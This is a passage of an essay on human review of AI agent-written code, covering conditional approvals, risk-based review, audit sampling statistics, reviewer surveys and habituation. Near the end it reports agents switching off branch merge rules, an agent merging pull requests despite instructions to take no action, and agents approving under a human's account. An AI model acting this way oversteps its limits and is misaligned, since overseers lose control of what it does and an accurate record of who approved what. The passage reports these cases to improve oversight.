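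*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) recommends a "confidence card" for each pull request that lists the agent's plan, main assumptions, alternatives and known edge cases. Boonstra's team gives reviewers an AI-written summary of what a change does, what it might break and how risky it is. But people may accept such summaries without checking them. In an example from *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), an agent links a small interface change to the wrong issue, and the change's author accepts the link. Other agents then summarise the change wrongly and choose a reviewer with the wrong expertise. Review requests should therefore also include evidence not written by a model, such as the test log.

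While the person decides, the harness should hold back the action and everything that depends on it, but let other work continue. In the database example, workers could still fix the help pages, but work on the reports that assume the column is gone would have to wait. If nobody answers, the harness should keep waiting or cancel the request, because treating silence as consent would approve the riskiest actions when people are too busy to review them.

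Boonstra's team lets reviewers approve a change on condition that its tests pass, to avoid 12-hour delays between time zones. This works only if software enforces the condition. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the technical lead at a financial software startup, describes how an engineer there approved two pull requests on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals without enforcing the condition, and both changes were merged without the fix. Manji recommends requesting changes instead of writing conditions into an approval.

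The code may also change while a request waits, so an approval should cover only the version the person saw. At Manji's company, GitHub withdrew 106 approvals in less than three weeks because of later commits, but it did this only on protected branches. On unprotected branches, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. Six of them had been approved only in earlier versions, and their tests had not started. The tests later passed, and the combined change got a new approval before it reached the main branch.

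### Five ways to spend the same hours

In the earlier example, a reviewing agent flagged 135 of 1,000 changes and passed the other 865, including 10 of the 50 defective ones. Reading the flagged changes took 22.5 hours. A team could spend those hours in other ways:

| Approach | What 22.5 hours buy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything briefly | 81 seconds per change | Faults that take context or a test run to find |
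| Read only what agents flag | Ten minutes on each of 135 flagged changes | The 10 defects that the agents passed |
| Read by risk class | Ten minutes on each of the 135 riskiest changes | Defects in changes that look harmless |
| Review plans before coding | Half an hour on each of 45 plans | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Audit a random sample of approved changes | Ten minutes on each of 135 approved changes | Any defect outside the sample, on average 8.4 of the 10 |

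Reading every change briefly is the weakest option when changes are large. At Thoughtworks' pace of 500 lines in half an hour, a person reads about 22 lines in 81 seconds. Reading only flagged changes has people review the code where most of the defects are, but it relies completely on the reviewing agents to find them.

Reviewing changes by risk class depends on how the team measures risk. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) suggests thresholds such as the number of files or lines changed. These are easy to automate but would let through a two-line mistake in a payment function. Bejar (2026), in *We Have a Code Review Problem*, proposes that the depth of human review should equal risk plus uncertainty, minus confidence in the other checks. No one can actually calculate this, but it is a sensible way to rank changes by how much review they need. For example, a small change to payments may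 need more attention than a large one with strong tests.

Teams can also base the classes on data. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to files that describe servers, databases and networks. It suggests delegating ordinary modifications to agents and having people check riskier types of change for particular problems. For instance, 24.1% of agents' extensions broadened access permissions, and about a quarter of their migrations and removals might destroy stored data. The study also treats similar acceptance rates for agents' and people's changes as a good sign, but this evidence is weaker because maintainers may accept faulty code.

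Reviewing plans can prevent a mistake from spreading to dozens of tasks, and it greatly reduced defects in one of the SPOQ experiments. But developers who use agents may be tempted to skip this step. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Because agents can build a prototype so quickly, some interviewees now discuss the design in the same pull request as the code, when changing the design means redoing finished work.

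Only the random audit estimates how many defects the reviewing agents miss, so it works best as a small addition to the other approaches.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen approvals and finds no defects. If the true defect rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random approvals contain no defect is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

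(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 approvals, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. At any higher defect rate, a sample of 300 with no defects would occur less than 5% of the time. If the auditor had found one defect, the bound would be about 1.6%.

A 1% defect rate can still mean many defects. Manji cites Anthropic's report that it merges over 30,000 changes a day, 1% of which would be over 300 defective changes. The bound also applies only to the models and kinds of work in the sample, so a team that changes its reviewing model has to take a new sample.

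The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every defect. If the auditor recognises only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*ns*). With *s* at 50%, the team can conclude from the same clean audit only that the defect rate is probably below 2%. The team can estimate *s* by mixing changes with known defects into the sample. Auditors should also form their own view before reading the reviewing agent's comments, or they may overlook the same defects the agent missed.

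Random audits are unlikely to catch rare, severe faults. If one approval in 10,000 would delete customer data, a sample of 300 would contain no such approval 97% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean audits, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Having people read every change to code that can delete data, and setting the harness to deny agents permission to delete it, takes far less work. Releasing changes to a few users first and keeping backups where agents can't reach them limit the damage from faults that still get through.

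### What reviewers ask for and what it costs them

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they review changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI:

| Answer | Written by people | Written mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the critical cases myself is what convinces me to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
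| Tests of the risky behaviour are what convince me to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership makes me stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests on AI-written changes, but less likely to accept tests as sufficient proof. That makes sense if an agent wrote both the tests and the code.

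Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Keeping changes simple may therefore protect a project better than telling reviewers to be suspicious of AI.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common. An author can produce an AI-written pull request in minutes and leave the reviewer to work out why it exists and whether anyone has tested it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* also found extra review work in project records, where AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code.

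Reviewers shift some of the work of review to authors. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 66.5% require passing tests, 56.9% a clear description and 41.8% evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Even passing tests often aren't enough. For changes that supposedly leave the program's behaviour the same, 52.3% would probably accept a person's version without further explanation, but only 19.7% would probably accept an AI's. The survey probably exaggerates this gap, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned explanation from a human.

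The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey also favoured moving work back to the code's authors, and wanted more support from their organisation for reviewing. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors fix what an AI review finds before they ask another developer to look.

### Whether AI helps people find more defects

OpenAI uses a reviewing model to help people supervise its coding agents. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that it reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Her test for whether a comment is worth making weighs its benefit against the cost of checking it and the harm if it is wrong. In symbols, it is worth making if

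*pS* > *V* + (1 − *p*)*F*

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* the time it would save, *V* the time needed to check it and *F* the extra time lost if it is wrong. Suppose a comment has a 30% chance of being right, takes an hour to check and would waste another half hour if wrong. The expected cost is 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 81 minutes. If the bug would take ten hours to fix later, the expected saving is 180 minutes, so the model should report it. If the bug would take only one hour, the saving is 18 minutes and the model should leave it out.

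Trębacz several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. Developers' quick reactions are therefore an unreliable measure of whether a comment is accurate. Trębacz also doesn't compare reviewers who had the model's help with reviewers who didn't, so her figures can't show that people find more defects with it.

The controlled experiment mentioned earlier, which Yang and colleagues cite, did make that comparison. AI reviews didn't help experts find more of the serious problems or make them more confident in their work. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company. Developers there acted on many AI comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close.

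In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume. The most overloaded developers may be the most likely to use AI, so this doesn't prove that AI review has no benefit. But 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as design and intent, and only 14% disagreed. People's time may be better spent on these concerns, provided something else reliably catches low-level bugs.

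Manji's two engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One engineer ran a new test five times, and it failed three times although it had passed in continuous integration. Reviews that only repeated what the automatic checks had shown added little. This is two people's experience, but it suggests that human reviewers should gather new evidence instead of rereading what the agents have already read.

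### Whether approval becomes routine

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments. Approvals of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

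Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also receive more approvals and fewer comments. The agents improved during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. A team could test its reviewers by periodically adding known defects to their queues and checking whether they catch fewer over time.

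At Google, Boonstra saw developers who faced a constant stream of small requests, such as approving a changed line or a tool call, begin to click "Approve" reflexively. Her team now keeps approval requests out of evenings and weekends. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. Escalating fewer decisions should also help, since each unnecessary request makes people more likely to approve the next one without looking.

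### Who answers for a change that nobody read

A company that requires human approval may be unable to prove that a person approved a given change. From 3 October 2026, Manji's startup required every change to the main branch to be approved by someone other than its author. Excluding automatic dependency updates, all 263 merges in the next two weeks met this rule. But in 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, and he kept no record of which. An auditor would have concluded that a second person had approved every change.

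Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. Agents also shouldn't be able to change the merge rules. His agents had administrator rights, and in late September they repeatedly switched off the rules to merge individual changes, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. Written instructions didn't reliably limit the agents either. One agent told to research and take no action merged two pull requests.

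Organisations differ widely in how much human involvement they require. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid human review of code. Guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project require human review of every pull request. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

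A reviewer can learn from a disclosure how someone produced the code, but not whether anyone understands it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 33.9% of respondents wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" with AI-written work, compared with 16.3% for human-written work. About the same share wanted the name of a future maintainer for both. Reviewers seem to want someone who understands the change, and naming a maintainer doesn't guarantee that.

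Nobody can honestly make that statement about code they haven't read. A company can still hold a named person responsible for releasing it unread, choosing the checks it had to pass and dealing with any failure. That responsibility is real only if the person has the authority to stop the release. The company should also state what an approval means. One of Manji's engineers used agents to read changes line by line, so the engineer's approval meant only that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change.
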